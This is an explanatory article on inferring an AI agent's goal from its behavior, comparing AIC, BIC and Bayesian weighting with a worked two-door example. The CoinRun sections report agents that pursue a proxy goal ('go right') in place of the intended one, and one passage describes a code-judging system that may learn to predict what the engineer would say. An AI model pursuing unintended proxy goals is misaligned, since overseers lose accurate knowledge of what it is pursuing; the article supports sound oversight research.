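# Prediction-Oriented and Truth-Oriented Weighting of Hypotheses About an AI Agent's Goal

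## What does it mean to weigh hypotheses about an AI agent's goal?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, steers a robot or edits code. People who oversee an agent often want to know its goal. They can record the situations it meets and the actions it takes, but they have to infer the goal, and usually more than one goal fits the record. An observer can list the candidate goals and give each a weight between zero and one, with the weights adding up to one.

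A goal hypothesis here is a claim about what an agent is pursuing that is precise enough to give each possible action a probability. "The agent wants the coin" is too vague to weigh because it doesn't specify those probabilities. The meaning of a hypothesis's weight, such as 0.8, depends on the method used to assign it. Some methods favor the hypothesis that should best predict further behavior, while others favor the one most likely to be true, and the two kinds of method can favor different hypotheses given the same record of behavior.

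### From a goal to a probability for each action

To calculate how probable an action is given a goal, an observer must also make assumptions about how the agent plans and how often it errs. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) specified these assumptions in a model of how people infer each other's goals. The agents moved through small grid mazes with three marked targets, A, B and C. Each step carried a penalty until the agent reached its target, so a rational agent would take the shortest path. The value of a move from a given square is the negative of the expected total penalty for the rest of the trip. The model assumes that the agent tends to choose moves of high value, and a noise parameter sets how strictly it does so.

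The noise keeps one unexplained detour from eliminating a goal hypothesis. If the agent were assumed to be a perfect planner, it would always pick the single best action for its goal, so a hypothesis about that goal would give every other action a probability of zero. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists handle the same difficulty. They assume that the decision maker responds to things the observer cannot see, so the decision maker's optimal choices look partly random to the observer. An "error rate" may therefore measure the observer's ignorance as much as the agent's mistakes.

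Two rules for turning values into probabilities are common. Under the simpler one, called the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action at random with a fixed probability ε. This makes every mistake equally probable, whether the agent steps into a pit or takes a slightly longer route.

The other rule, the softmax or logit rule, makes probability rise exponentially with value:

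P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ sets the amount of noise. With two actions and σ = 1, the agent picks the better action 73 percent of the time if its value is one unit higher, and 95 percent of the time if it is three units higher. The agent approaches a perfect planner as σ shrinks toward zero, and its choices approach random draws as σ grows. Under this rule, mistakes that lose more value are rarer, which is often more believable, but the observer now has to state how much better one outcome is than another.

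Given a choice rule, the observer can score a hypothesis against the record. The likelihood is the probability of the whole sequence of observed actions under the hypothesis. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, each in the situation where it occurred. Over a thousand actions that product is tiny, so people use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The log-likelihood is zero if the hypothesis predicted every action with certainty and negative otherwise.

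Usually nobody knows ε or σ beforehand, so the observer tries different values and keeps the one that makes the log-likelihood highest. A number adjusted to the data in this way is a fitted parameter, and k is the number of fitted parameters in a hypothesis. k can be as small as one or very large. For example, Rawat and Rust mention a model of travelers' route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips.

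This kind of work is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, and training produces behavior that earns it. The inverse problem starts from behavior and looks for the reward. Rawat and Rust trace the field to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, whose method picks a single reward function by requiring the observed behavior to score higher than every alternative by a margin. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method instead returns many candidate reward functions with weights. It puts a prior probability on each possible reward function, uses the softmax rule for the likelihood, and draws samples from the resulting distribution.

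### CoinRun: one record, two goals

The best-known case of an agent whose behavior fitted two goals comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level.

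In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated game levels for 200 million time steps. Every level had a coin at its right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. When they tested the agent with the coin in random reachable places, it still avoided obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The new situations are off-distribution, meaning absent or rare among those in which the agent trained or in which people observed it.

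The training record also fitted a third goal, reaching the end wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This was a separating test, a situation in which rival goal hypotheses predict different actions, and the result counts heavily against the wall hypothesis. However, the network's critic, a second component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different proxies for the coin, so "the agent's goal" here means the goal that fits its actions.

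A success rate alone can be misleading evidence of an agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and ran the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a crude policy that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. Coins often lie in the path of an agent that simply moves right, and the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from skill at dodging monsters.

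Langosco and colleagues also weighed goals explicitly in a 20-by-20 grid, where a goal is a square to reach. They gave every candidate square the same prior probability and used the ε-greedy rule, averaging over all values of ε instead of fitting one. They then tested whether some goal explained an agent's path better than a fixed table of reflexes did. The probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.0674 for one that wandered until it hit a memorized route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

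Later work has mostly examined when agents learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to learn to follow it anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can still count as nearly optimal if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum. The theorem does not estimate how often this happens. An observer has the same difficulty as the training process in telling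 the goals apart, because rare situations contribute little to the log-likelihood.

Knowing how an agent was trained does not settle what its goal is either. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it preferred color to shape. They reported that their results held across several random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the preference for color, but also reports that changing only the seed can produce a preference for shape instead. The same hypotheses may therefore need different weights for two agents trained in the same way.

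Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then let each choose between objects in 276 new pairings. They gave each object a score and used the softmax rule to turn scores into choice probabilities. Scores fitted to some of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the rest. This is decent support for the softmax rule outside the training situations, but the mazes are a toy setting, and the figure measures only which object the agents chose more often, not how much more often. Goals from the first stage of training also left traces after the second, so an observer who knows an agent's training history has a reason not to start with equal weights on all hypotheses about its goal.

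The ambiguity also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict what the human engineer would say, and these predictions differ on code written to fool the engineer.

### Why keep several hypotheses, and what the weights are for

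Weighting keeps several goals under consideration in case later evidence favors one that doesn't currently score best. Anyone who had seen only CoinRun's training levels would have been wrong to pick one goal and drop the rest, because "coin" and "right" fit equally well and the deciding evidence was still to come. Baker and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale when they paused their animations and asked 16 people to rate the three targets. While an agent was rounding a wall on the shortest path to both A and B, people gave the two similar ratings, and one further step was often enough to decide between them. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. People who watched an agent ignore the gap thought B unlikely, but they quickly raised their ratings of B when the agent turned toward it after all, which they could not have done if they had already ruled it out.

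Weights can also guide action before the evidence arrives. Armstrong and colleagues' method used the CoinRun training data and reward-free exploration of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that maximized the average of the two, in effect giving each a weight of one half, got the coin in 65.42 percent of random-coin levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. When a person told the system which candidate was right, the figure rose to 71.70 percent. The method is a company's proprietary algorithm and the test covers only one game, so the results illustrate the idea but are little evidence of how widely it applies.

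Prediction-oriented weighting ranks hypotheses by how well they should predict new data from the same source. Its main example is AIC, the Akaike information criterion. Truth-oriented weighting ranks hypotheses by the probability that each one generated the data. This is the Bayesian posterior probability, which BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates.

In practice the aims overlap. Baker and colleagues first compute a posterior probability for each goal, which is a truth-oriented weight, and then use those weights to average the predictions made under each goal about the agent's next actions. The aims differ in what the method is meant to get right, and much of that difference depends on the phrase "from the same source".

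Rawat and Rust draw a related distinction in economics, between models that summarize behavior and models that try to recover the preferences behind it. Their example is the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been very high and has hardly varied. A summary of past purchases therefore offers little guide to what a tax cut would do, whereas a model of what buyers want can simulate one. This distinction is between kinds of model, and one could apply AIC or BIC to either. But it shows why someone interested only in prediction may still care which goal is the true one. The agent's next situation may have no close precedent in the record.

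### The two-door example

We can compare the methods using a small invented example in which an agent chooses between two doors 1,000 times. One door always leads to the exit. Coins are behind the exit door in 500 of the choices and behind the other door in the remaining 500.

Under the first hypothesis, H1, the agent seeks the exit and takes the wrong door at a constant error rate ε, whatever the coins are doing. That is one fitted parameter, k = 1. With two doors and an exit of constant value, the ε-greedy and softmax rules amount to the same thing, so nothing hangs on the choice between them. Under the second hypothesis, H2, the agent seeks the exit but also feels a pull toward coins:

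log [P(exit door) / P(wrong door)] = θ + λc

Here c is +1 when the coins are behind the exit door and −1 when they are behind the wrong door. The number θ is the error rate in another form, λ is the strength of the pull, and k = 2.

Suppose the agent takes the wrong door 90 times, 36 times when the coins are behind the exit door and 54 times when they are behind the wrong one. H1 fits best with ε = 0.09 and reaches a log-likelihood of about −302.5. H2 can fit the two error rates separately, at 7.2 and 10.8 percent, and reaches about −300.5. This gain of 2 means that the fitted H2 makes the observed sequence about 7.4 times as probable as the fitted H1 does. On the scale of twice the log-likelihood, which statisticians usually use for AIC and BIC, the gain is 4.

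Setting λ to zero turns H2 into H1, so H2's best log-likelihood can't be lower than H1's. Its better fit therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent cares about coins. An agent indifferent to coins would still produce some imbalance between the two counts, here 36 and 54, by luck, and λ would fit that imbalance. AIC and BIC differ in how much the extra parameter must improve the log-likelihood before H2 gets more weight than H1.

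## What does AIC measure, and what do its weights mean?

In the two-door example, some of H2's gain of 2 in log-likelihood may be luck. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much of such a gain to discount. His criterion, AIC, estimates how well each hypothesis, once fitted to this record, would predict a second record from the same source.

### From KL divergence to a formula

Akaike's starting point was KL divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using one probability distribution in place of the true one. If f is the true distribution of the agent's choices and g is the distribution that a hypothesis gives, then

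KL(f, g) = E[log f(x)] − E[log g(x)]

where E is the average over choices x that come from f. Nobody knows f, so nobody can compute the first term. But that term is the same for every hypothesis and drops out when an observer compares them. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, point out that only the second term needs estimating. It is the expected log-likelihood on new data, and the hypothesis with the highest value loses the least.

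Fitted parameters complicate matters, because the observer has to predict new choices with parameter values estimated from old ones. Akaike's target therefore takes two averages, one over the record y that supplies the parameter values and one over a new record x:

Target = E_y E_x [log g(x | θ̂(y))]

Here θ̂(y) stands for the parameter values that fit y best. The two records are independent, but they come from the same distribution.

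The obvious estimate of this target is the fitted hypothesis's log-likelihood on y itself. That estimate is too high because, as *On Model Selection in Cosmology* (2019) explains, it uses the same data to choose the parameter and to evaluate the result. Suppose that H1 is true and the agent's real error rate is 9 percent. In 1,000 choices it will make about 90 mistakes, give or take 9. If it makes 99, the observer fits ε = 0.099, which gives this record a log-likelihood 0.48 higher than the real rate would. But the nine extra mistakes were due to chance, and on a new record of 1,000 choices the fitted rate will do 0.47 worse than the real one, on average. The old record therefore overstates the fitted rate's advantage over the real rate by 0.95. Over many records this overstatement averages about 1, and each further fitted parameter adds about 1 more.

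*Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) derives the general result by expanding the log-likelihood around the best parameter values. The first-order term averages to zero. The second-order term multiplies the squared estimation error by the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. More data make the fall sharper and the estimation error smaller, and the two effects cancel. The total bias is therefore about k, regardless of how many choices the record holds.

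Subtracting k from the maximized log-likelihood log L̂ corrects the bias. Akaike then multiplied by −2, for what Burnham and Anderson call "historical reasons", so lower scores are better:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L̂

H1 has one parameter and a log-likelihood of about −302.5, so its AIC is about 607. H2 has two parameters and a log-likelihood of about −300.5, so its AIC is about 605. H2's better fit lowers its AIC by 4 points relative to H1's, and its extra parameter adds 2 back, so H2 leads by 2 points.

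*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) describes AIC as a way to estimate, without setting any data aside, how well a hypothesis fitted to one record would score on another. An observer with plenty of records could skip the formula and compute this test-set score directly.

### What the derivation assumes

AIC's most important assumption for goal attribution is that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. In the two-door record, the coins are behind the exit door half the time, and AIC estimates how well H1 and H2 would predict another record with that mix. If the agent moves to a building where the coins are always behind the wrong door, the fitted H1 predicts mistakes in 9 percent of choices and the fitted H2 predicts 10.8 percent. The 2-point lead does not estimate which hypothesis would predict better there, though some later criteria allow for a known change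 of distribution.

For the CoinRun agent, the hypotheses "get the coin" and "go right" have the same k and the same log-likelihood on the training levels if they use the same choice rule. Their AIC scores are therefore equal, and would stay equal after a hundred million more training levels. Equal scores are correct for what AIC measures, since both hypotheses would predict further training levels equally well.

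The derivation also needs a large sample relative to k. For smaller samples Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected version,

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of observations. They advise using it unless n is more than about 40 times the largest k on the list. With 1,000 choices and two parameters the correction is about 0.01, so the two-door observer can ignore it. The Google Maps route model is a different matter. It has more than three parameters for every trip in its data, and unless each trip counts as a great many separate observations, the approximation behind AIC gives no reason to trust the penalty.

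Finally, a bias of exactly k depends on the hypothesis being true, or close to it. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, replaces k with a quantity that holds more generally but is harder to estimate. Burnham and Anderson argue that this quantity is often close to k, which is why they use AIC even when nobody believes that the list contains a true hypothesis. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, note that people rarely use Takeuchi's criterion because it takes a lot of computation.

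### Turning scores into weights

A single AIC score means little by itself. Burnham and Anderson have seen values from −600 to 340,000, depending mostly on the size of the data set. Only differences matter, so the first step is to subtract the lowest score on the list from each of the others: Δᵢ = AICᵢ − AICmin. The Akaike weight of hypothesis i is then

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δᵣ/2)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses on the list. In the two-door example Δ is 0 for H2 and 2 for H1. The exponentials are 1 and 0.368, which gives H2 about 73 percent of the weight and H1 about 27 percent.

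AIC divides H2's 7.4-fold advantage in likelihood by e, about 2.7, for its extra parameter. This leaves a ratio of weights of 2.7, equivalent to a difference of 2 AIC points, which is weak evidence for H2. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a hypothesis within 2 points of the leader still has substantial support, one that trails by 4 to 7 has considerably less, and one that trails by more than 10 has essentially none.

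Each weight depends on which other hypotheses are on the list, although the ratio of two weights does not. Suppose the observer adds H3, under which the agent has the pull toward coins and also favors the left-hand door, and the new parameter doesn't improve the fit. H3 scores 607, the same as H1. The weights become 58 percent for H2 and 21 percent each for H1 and H3. The hypotheses that include a pull toward coins now hold 79 percent between them, up from 73, although the observer has no new evidence about coins. Burnham and Anderson add up weights in this way to judge how important a variable is, but they warn that the list needs a balance of models with and without that variable.

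They designed the weights largely for averaging predictions. When the coins are behind the wrong door, H1 predicts a mistake 9 percent of the time and H2 10.8 percent, and the weighted average is 10.3 percent. To test averaging, they simulated data modeled on body measurements of 252 men, with 13 measurements available to predict body density. They built 13 versions of the truth, ranging from one in which a single measurement mattered to one in which all 13 did, and drew 10,000 samples from each. In every version, averaging with weights based on AICc gave a lower mean squared prediction error than using only the top-scoring model, by 13 to 27 percent. The new cases came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the simulation supports averaging only for that kind of prediction.

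### Why 73 percent is not the probability that H2 is true

Burnham and Anderson read an Akaike weight as the probability that a hypothesis is the best on the list in the KL sense. For the two doors, this means a 73 percent probability that H2, with parameters fitted to 1,000 choices, is closer to the agent's real behavior than H1 is. A false hypothesis can be best in this sense. Suppose the agent is slightly drawn to coins, with real error rates of 8.5 and 9.5 percent, so that H2 is true and H1 is false. With only 1,000 choices to estimate such a small difference, H2's fitted error rates will usually be further off than H1's single rate. H1 predicts better on average until the real gap reaches about 1.8 percentage points. With 100,000 choices the break-even gap falls to about 0.18 points, and H2 becomes the better predictor of the same agent. The best hypothesis in the KL sense can therefore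 change with the length of the record while the agent's motives stay the same.

An Akaike weight can be read as the probability that a hypothesis is the best one. Burnham and Anderson call this reading heuristic within KL theory, but they also give it a Bayesian justification. The weights approximate posterior probabilities if the prior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to exp(½k log n − k), which they call a "savvy" prior. For 1,000 choices, this prior makes H2 about 11.6 times as probable as H1 before the observer has looked at any of them. For a million choices, it makes H2 368 times as probable.

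*Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that such priors strongly favor complex models, sometimes virtually ignoring all but the most complex from the outset. Burnham and Anderson reply that a larger sample lets an observer usefully estimate more parameters, so the prior should depend on sample size. That makes sense for a prior about which fitted hypothesis will predict best, but much less for a prior about what the agent wants, because recording an agent for longer doesn't make it more likely to care about coins. An observer who wants the probability of a second motive has to state a prior about motives, which AIC doesn't include.

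### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Another way to estimate predictive performance is to hide part of the record and predict it from the rest. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the observer removes one choice, fits the hypothesis to the other 999, and records the log-probability that the fitted hypothesis gives to the missing choice. The observer repeats this for every choice and adds up the 1,000 log-probabilities to get the score. The parameters used to predict each choice are fitted without it, so the score needs no separate penalty for complexity.

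For H1, leaving out one of the 90 mistakes gives an error rate of 89/999 among the remaining choices, and leaving out one of the 910 correct choices gives 90/999. H1's score is −303.5, about 1.0 below its fitted log-likelihood. The same procedure gives H2 a score of −302.6, about 2.0 below its fitted log-likelihood. Each drop is about equal to the hypothesis's number of parameters. On AIC's doubled scale, H2 leads by 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 under AIC itself.

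Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that this agreement is general. As the amount of data grows, the leave-one-out score approaches the maximized log-likelihood minus the number of parameters, which is AIC apart from the factor of −2. His key assumption was that the model is true. Without that assumption, the term subtracted is more complicated than the number of parameters, and statisticians disagree about how cross-validation then compares with the alternatives.

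The equivalence makes AIC easier to interpret for anyone who finds KL divergence abstract, and it also shows AIC's limits. Each hidden choice comes from the same record as the choices used to predict it, so if the coin is always at the right-hand end in that record, leave-one-out cross-validation never tests a prediction on a level where the coin is somewhere else.

### Efficiency

The usual theoretical case for AIC is that it is efficient, meaning that its prediction loss approaches that of the best candidate as data grow. Ding and colleagues define this loss as the excess over the true distribution's loss, since even a perfect account of a noisy agent can't predict every choice. Without that subtraction, the test would be too easy, because if H1 is true, the predictions of fitted H1 and fitted H2 both converge on the truth and the ratio of their total losses approaches 1. But H1's expected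 excess loss on a new record of the same length is about 0.5 and H2's is about 1, and this ratio of one half stays the same as data grow.

AIC is efficient when every candidate is an approximation and longer records justify ever more detailed candidates. It is not efficient when the list contains a true hypothesis and a larger one that includes it, as in the two-door situation if H1 is true. Ding and colleagues simulated both cases with series of 500 numbers, using candidates that predicted each number from up to 15 previous ones. They measured efficiency as the lowest excess loss among the candidates divided by the selected model's excess loss, so 1 is perfect. When no candidate was exactly right, AIC averaged 0.77 and BIC, which has a heavier penalty, averaged 0.56. When the true model used three previous numbers, AIC averaged 0.78 and BIC 0.99. In that case, the models AIC selected used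 an average of 3.95 previous numbers, almost one too many.

### A spurious second motive in 15.7 percent of records

AIC's tendency to select too large a model persists with more data. Suppose the agent is indifferent to coins, so H1 is true. In large samples, twice H2's gain in log-likelihood then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 2, so it selects H2 whenever this quantity exceeds 2. The probability of that stays at 15.7 percent as n grows.

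Even a million choices don't make AIC less likely to select H2 by mistake. With 1,000 choices, AIC selects H2 once the two observed error rates differ by about 2.6 percentage points. With 100,000, a difference of 0.26 points is enough, because the log-likelihood is more sensitive to small differences. Differences due to chance shrink at the same rate, so they cross the threshold as often as before. AIC is therefore inconsistent, since a consistent method selects the true model with probability approaching one as the data grow, provided that model is on the list.

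Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023) point out in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion* that choosing by AIC between two hypotheses that differ by one parameter amounts to a likelihood ratio test with a threshold of p = 0.157 instead of the customary 0.05. They also generated 1,000 data sets of 150 observations in which one variable had no effect. The model with that variable scored better on AIC than the same model without it in 12.8 percent of the data sets when both models included the variable that did matter, and in 13.8 percent when neither did. These rates are somewhat below the 15.7 percent that the threshold implies.

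The 15.7 percent is how often AIC would be wrong over many records from indifferent agents, not the probability that the result in the two-door example is luck. H2's gain in that example was 4 points, twice what it needed, and an indifferent agent would produce a gain that large in about 5 percent of records.

When AIC wrongly selects H2, predictions suffer little, because the fitted pull toward coins is small. A large one would rarely arise by luck. On a new record of the same length, the mistake lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.8 units on average. Spread over 1,000 choices, this reduces the probability given to each actual choice by about 0.2 percent, and spread over a million the reduction is negligible. Ding and colleagues say that a model selected for prediction may be a "lucky winner" among close competitors and still predict about as well as any of them, but that using such a model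 for insight can be severely misleading.

Someone asking whether the agent has a second motive is in that second position. If the agent is indifferent to coins, reporting that it is drawn to them is wrong, however small the fitted pull. The problem grows with the number of motives considered. If an observer tests ten unrelated motives one at a time on an agent that has none of them, AIC has about an 82 percent chance of accepting at least one. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, hold that a measure of evidence should make both false alarms and misses vanish as data grow. AIC meets this standard for misses but not for false alarms. If the agent's real error rates were 7.2 and 10.8 percent, for example, AIC would miss the pull in about 28 percent of records with 1,000 choices and almost never with 10,000.

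Burnham and Anderson reply that the charge of inconsistency assumes an unrealistic case, in which the extra effect is exactly zero. They argue that effects in the life and social sciences usually taper off without reaching zero. But an AI program that receives no information about coins has a pull of exactly zero, so the 15.7 percent applies to it in full. A neural network whose input includes the coins may well respond to them slightly. H2 would then be true, but hardly anyone would call the response a motive. For such an agent, the size of λ is more informative than the choice between H1 and H2. The estimate in the two-door record is 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to 0.44. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a negligible pull to one that more than doubles the odds of a mistake when the coins move from the exit door to the other door.

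## What do BIC and Bayesian weights measure, and when do they find the true model?

Unlike AIC, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is drawn to coins, but the observer has to state some prior beliefs first. BIC is a somewhat less accurate shortcut that lets the observer avoid stating most of them.

### Bayes' rule for goal hypotheses

Let D be the record of behavior and P(Hᵢ) the prior probability of hypothesis i, meaning its probability before the observer has seen the record. The posterior probability, after the observer has seen it, is

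P(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σ P(D | Hᵣ) P(Hᵣ)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses on the list. For two hypotheses the rule is simpler in terms of odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by P(D | H2)/P(D | H1), a ratio that statisticians call the Bayes factor.

P(D | H) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, averaged over its parameters according to their prior:

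P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | φ, H) p(φ | H) dφ

Here φ stands for all the fitted parameters of H, and p(φ | H) is their prior density. AIC starts from the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior, including parameter values that fit badly.

The posterior probabilities add up to one, so the calculation proceeds as if one of the listed models were true. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* defends this as a working assumption, comparable to assuming that a single model is true when estimating its parameters.

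### Why averaging penalizes a flexible hypothesis

Suppose the observer considers every value of the agent's error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally probable. Under H1, which has one error rate, every total from 0 to 1,000 mistakes then has the same probability, 1 in 1,001. H2 has two independent error rates, one for each position of the coins. Each position has 501 possible counts of mistakes, so every pair of counts has a probability of 1 in 251,001.

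H2 gives every pair of counts the same probability, so the actual counts, 36 and 54, have a probability of 1 in 251,001. H1 gives a total of 90 mistakes a probability of 1 in 1,001, and if coins make no difference, 90 mistakes will split 36 to 54 about 1.2 percent of the time. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the actual counts a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under H1. The record is therefore about three times as probable under H1 as under H2, and if the two hypotheses started out equally probable, H2 ends up with a probability of 25 percent.

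H2 loses because it spreads its probability over lopsided results, such as 20 and 400, that are practically impossible under H1. But the simpler hypothesis doesn't always win. If the counts had been 30 and 60, H2 would have led by about 11 to 1.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, point out that the log marginal likelihood is also a prediction score. It equals the sum of the log-probabilities a hypothesis gives to the agent's actual choices when each is predicted from the prior and any earlier choices. On this reading, the Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the agent's successive choices, and neither has to be true for the comparison to make sense.

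This also explains why BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does. After i choices, the error in estimating one parameter lowers the log-likelihood of the next prediction by about 1/(2i), and over n choices these losses add up to roughly ½ log n. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids the large early losses because it predicts every choice, even the first, from the other 999.

### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

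The integral is often hard to compute. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, found what it comes to when the record is long. The likelihood then has a sharp peak at the best-fitting values φ̂, and near the peak the log-likelihood falls off as a quadratic. The likelihood itself therefore has the shape of a normal curve, whose integral is known:

P(D | H) ≈ L̂ · p(φ̂ | H) · (2π)^(k/2) · n^(−k/2) · |I|^(−1/2)

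L̂ is the maximized likelihood and I is the Fisher information from a single choice. The factor n^(−k/2) appears because the peak gets narrower in proportion to 1/√n in each of k directions, so a smaller and smaller share of the prior lies on parameter values that fit well. Taking logarithms gives

log P(D | H) ≈ log L̂ − (k/2) log n + remainder

The remainder stays bounded as n grows, so Schwarz dropped it. Multiplying by −2, to match the scale of AIC, gives

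BIC = k log n − 2 log L̂

The remainder that BIC drops contains the prior density of the parameters at their best-fitting values and the Fisher information. Schwarz approximated the posterior, so his remainder also contains the prior probability of the hypothesis. An observer who turns BIC scores directly into weights therefore gives every hypothesis on the list the same prior.

Kass and Raftery warn that BIC's estimate of the Bayes factor is generally off by some constant factor, even in very large samples. The logarithm of the Bayes factor usually grows with the data, so the error matters less for deciding which hypothesis leads, but it can still distort a weight such as 19 percent. The approximation happens to be good in the two-door example. With the uniform priors above, the exact log marginal likelihoods are −306.3 for H1 and −307.4 for H2, and the BIC approximations are −306.0 and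 −307.5.

Schwarz's proof assumes independent observations from one distribution and a restricted family of models. An agent's moves in a maze don't satisfy the first assumption, since each move determines the next situation. Kass and Raftery think the formula holds much more generally, but in 1995 they knew of no precise general theorem.

In BIC, n should count only the observations that carry information about the parameters. Kass and Raftery cite survival studies in which n is the number of deaths instead of the number of patients. In the two-door example, n is 1,000 because all 1,000 choices carry information about the pull toward coins. If coins had been present in only 20 of them, the other 980 would provide no information about the pull, and log 20, about 3.0, would be a more sensible penalty for λ than log 1,000.

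### The two-door record under BIC

BIC adds a penalty of log 1,000, or 6.9 points, for H2's extra parameter, whereas AIC adds 2. H2's better fit still lowers its score by 4 points relative to H1's, so H1 now leads by 2.9 points, with 612.0 against 614.9. Using BIC instead of AIC in the formula for Akaike weights gives H1 81 percent and H2 19 percent.

On the scale that Kass and Raftery recommend, a difference of 2 to 6 points is "positive" evidence, one step above "not worth more than a bare mention" and one below "strong". BIC gives modest support to H1, the hypothesis that the agent is indifferent to coins. A conventional significance test gives p = 0.046 and would reject H1 at the usual threshold. The test measures only how surprising the record is if H1 is true. The record is fairly surprising under H1, but it is more surprising under H2 when its probability is averaged over all the pulls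 that H2's prior allows.

AIC and BIC measure each hypothesis's fit in the same way and differ only in the penalty. AIC divides the fitted H2's roughly sevenfold advantage in likelihood by 2.7, and BIC divides it by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. Schwarz noted that his penalty is larger than Akaike's when there are at least eight observations.

Hypotheses with the same number of parameters get the same penalty, so it cancels when they are compared. If "get the coin" and "go right" each have one parameter, an error rate, the difference between their scores is the same under AIC and BIC, and so are their relative weights. The choice between AIC and BIC matters only when hypotheses have different numbers of parameters, for example when one of them adds a second motive.

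### Consistency

Unlike AIC, BIC is consistent if the true model is on the list. Suppose again that the agent is indifferent to coins. BIC selects H2 only if twice H2's gain in log-likelihood exceeds log n, where n is the number of choices. This happens in about 0.9 percent of records with 1,000 choices, 0.07 percent with 100,000, and 0.02 percent with a million, while AIC's rate stays the same.

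The penalty grows in proportion to log n. The gain that H2 gets by luck has the same distribution however long the record is, so the penalty eventually exceeds almost all lucky gains. The gain from a real pull grows in proportion to n, which is much faster than log n, so it eventually exceeds the penalty.

When H1 is true, H2 also describes the agent correctly, with λ = 0. BIC eventually selects H1, the smaller hypothesis. Burnham and Anderson describe BIC's target as the simplest of the hypotheses tied for closest to the truth. They call this hypothesis "quasi-true" because it may still be some distance from what generated the data. If the list lacks the true hypothesis, a posterior probability near 1 only identifies the best of those listed. No amount of data will separate the hypotheses unless the record includes situations in which they predict different actions.

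Consistency also assumes a fixed list of hypotheses, and if the list is long, BIC can fail to find the true model at realistic sample sizes. An observer who uses BIC to test ten unrelated motives one at a time, on an agent that has none of them, will accept at least one in about 8 percent of records with 1,000 choices. With a hundred motives, the figure is 58 percent. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* addresses this problem for equations of motion whose terms researchers choose from a large library. It proposes a penalty of log(n₀/p) for each parameter, where n₀ is the size of the library and p is the risk of including an unnecessary term that the researcher will accept. In the paper's benchmarks, this criterion identified the exact model more reliably than AIC, BIC or cross-validation.

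A Bayesian can make a similar correction through the prior. If the list has one hypothesis with no second motive and a hundred with one each, equal priors assign a 99 percent probability to the agent having some second motive, which hardly anyone would choose deliberately. Giving half the prior to the single-motive hypothesis and dividing the other half among the hundred would be easier to defend.

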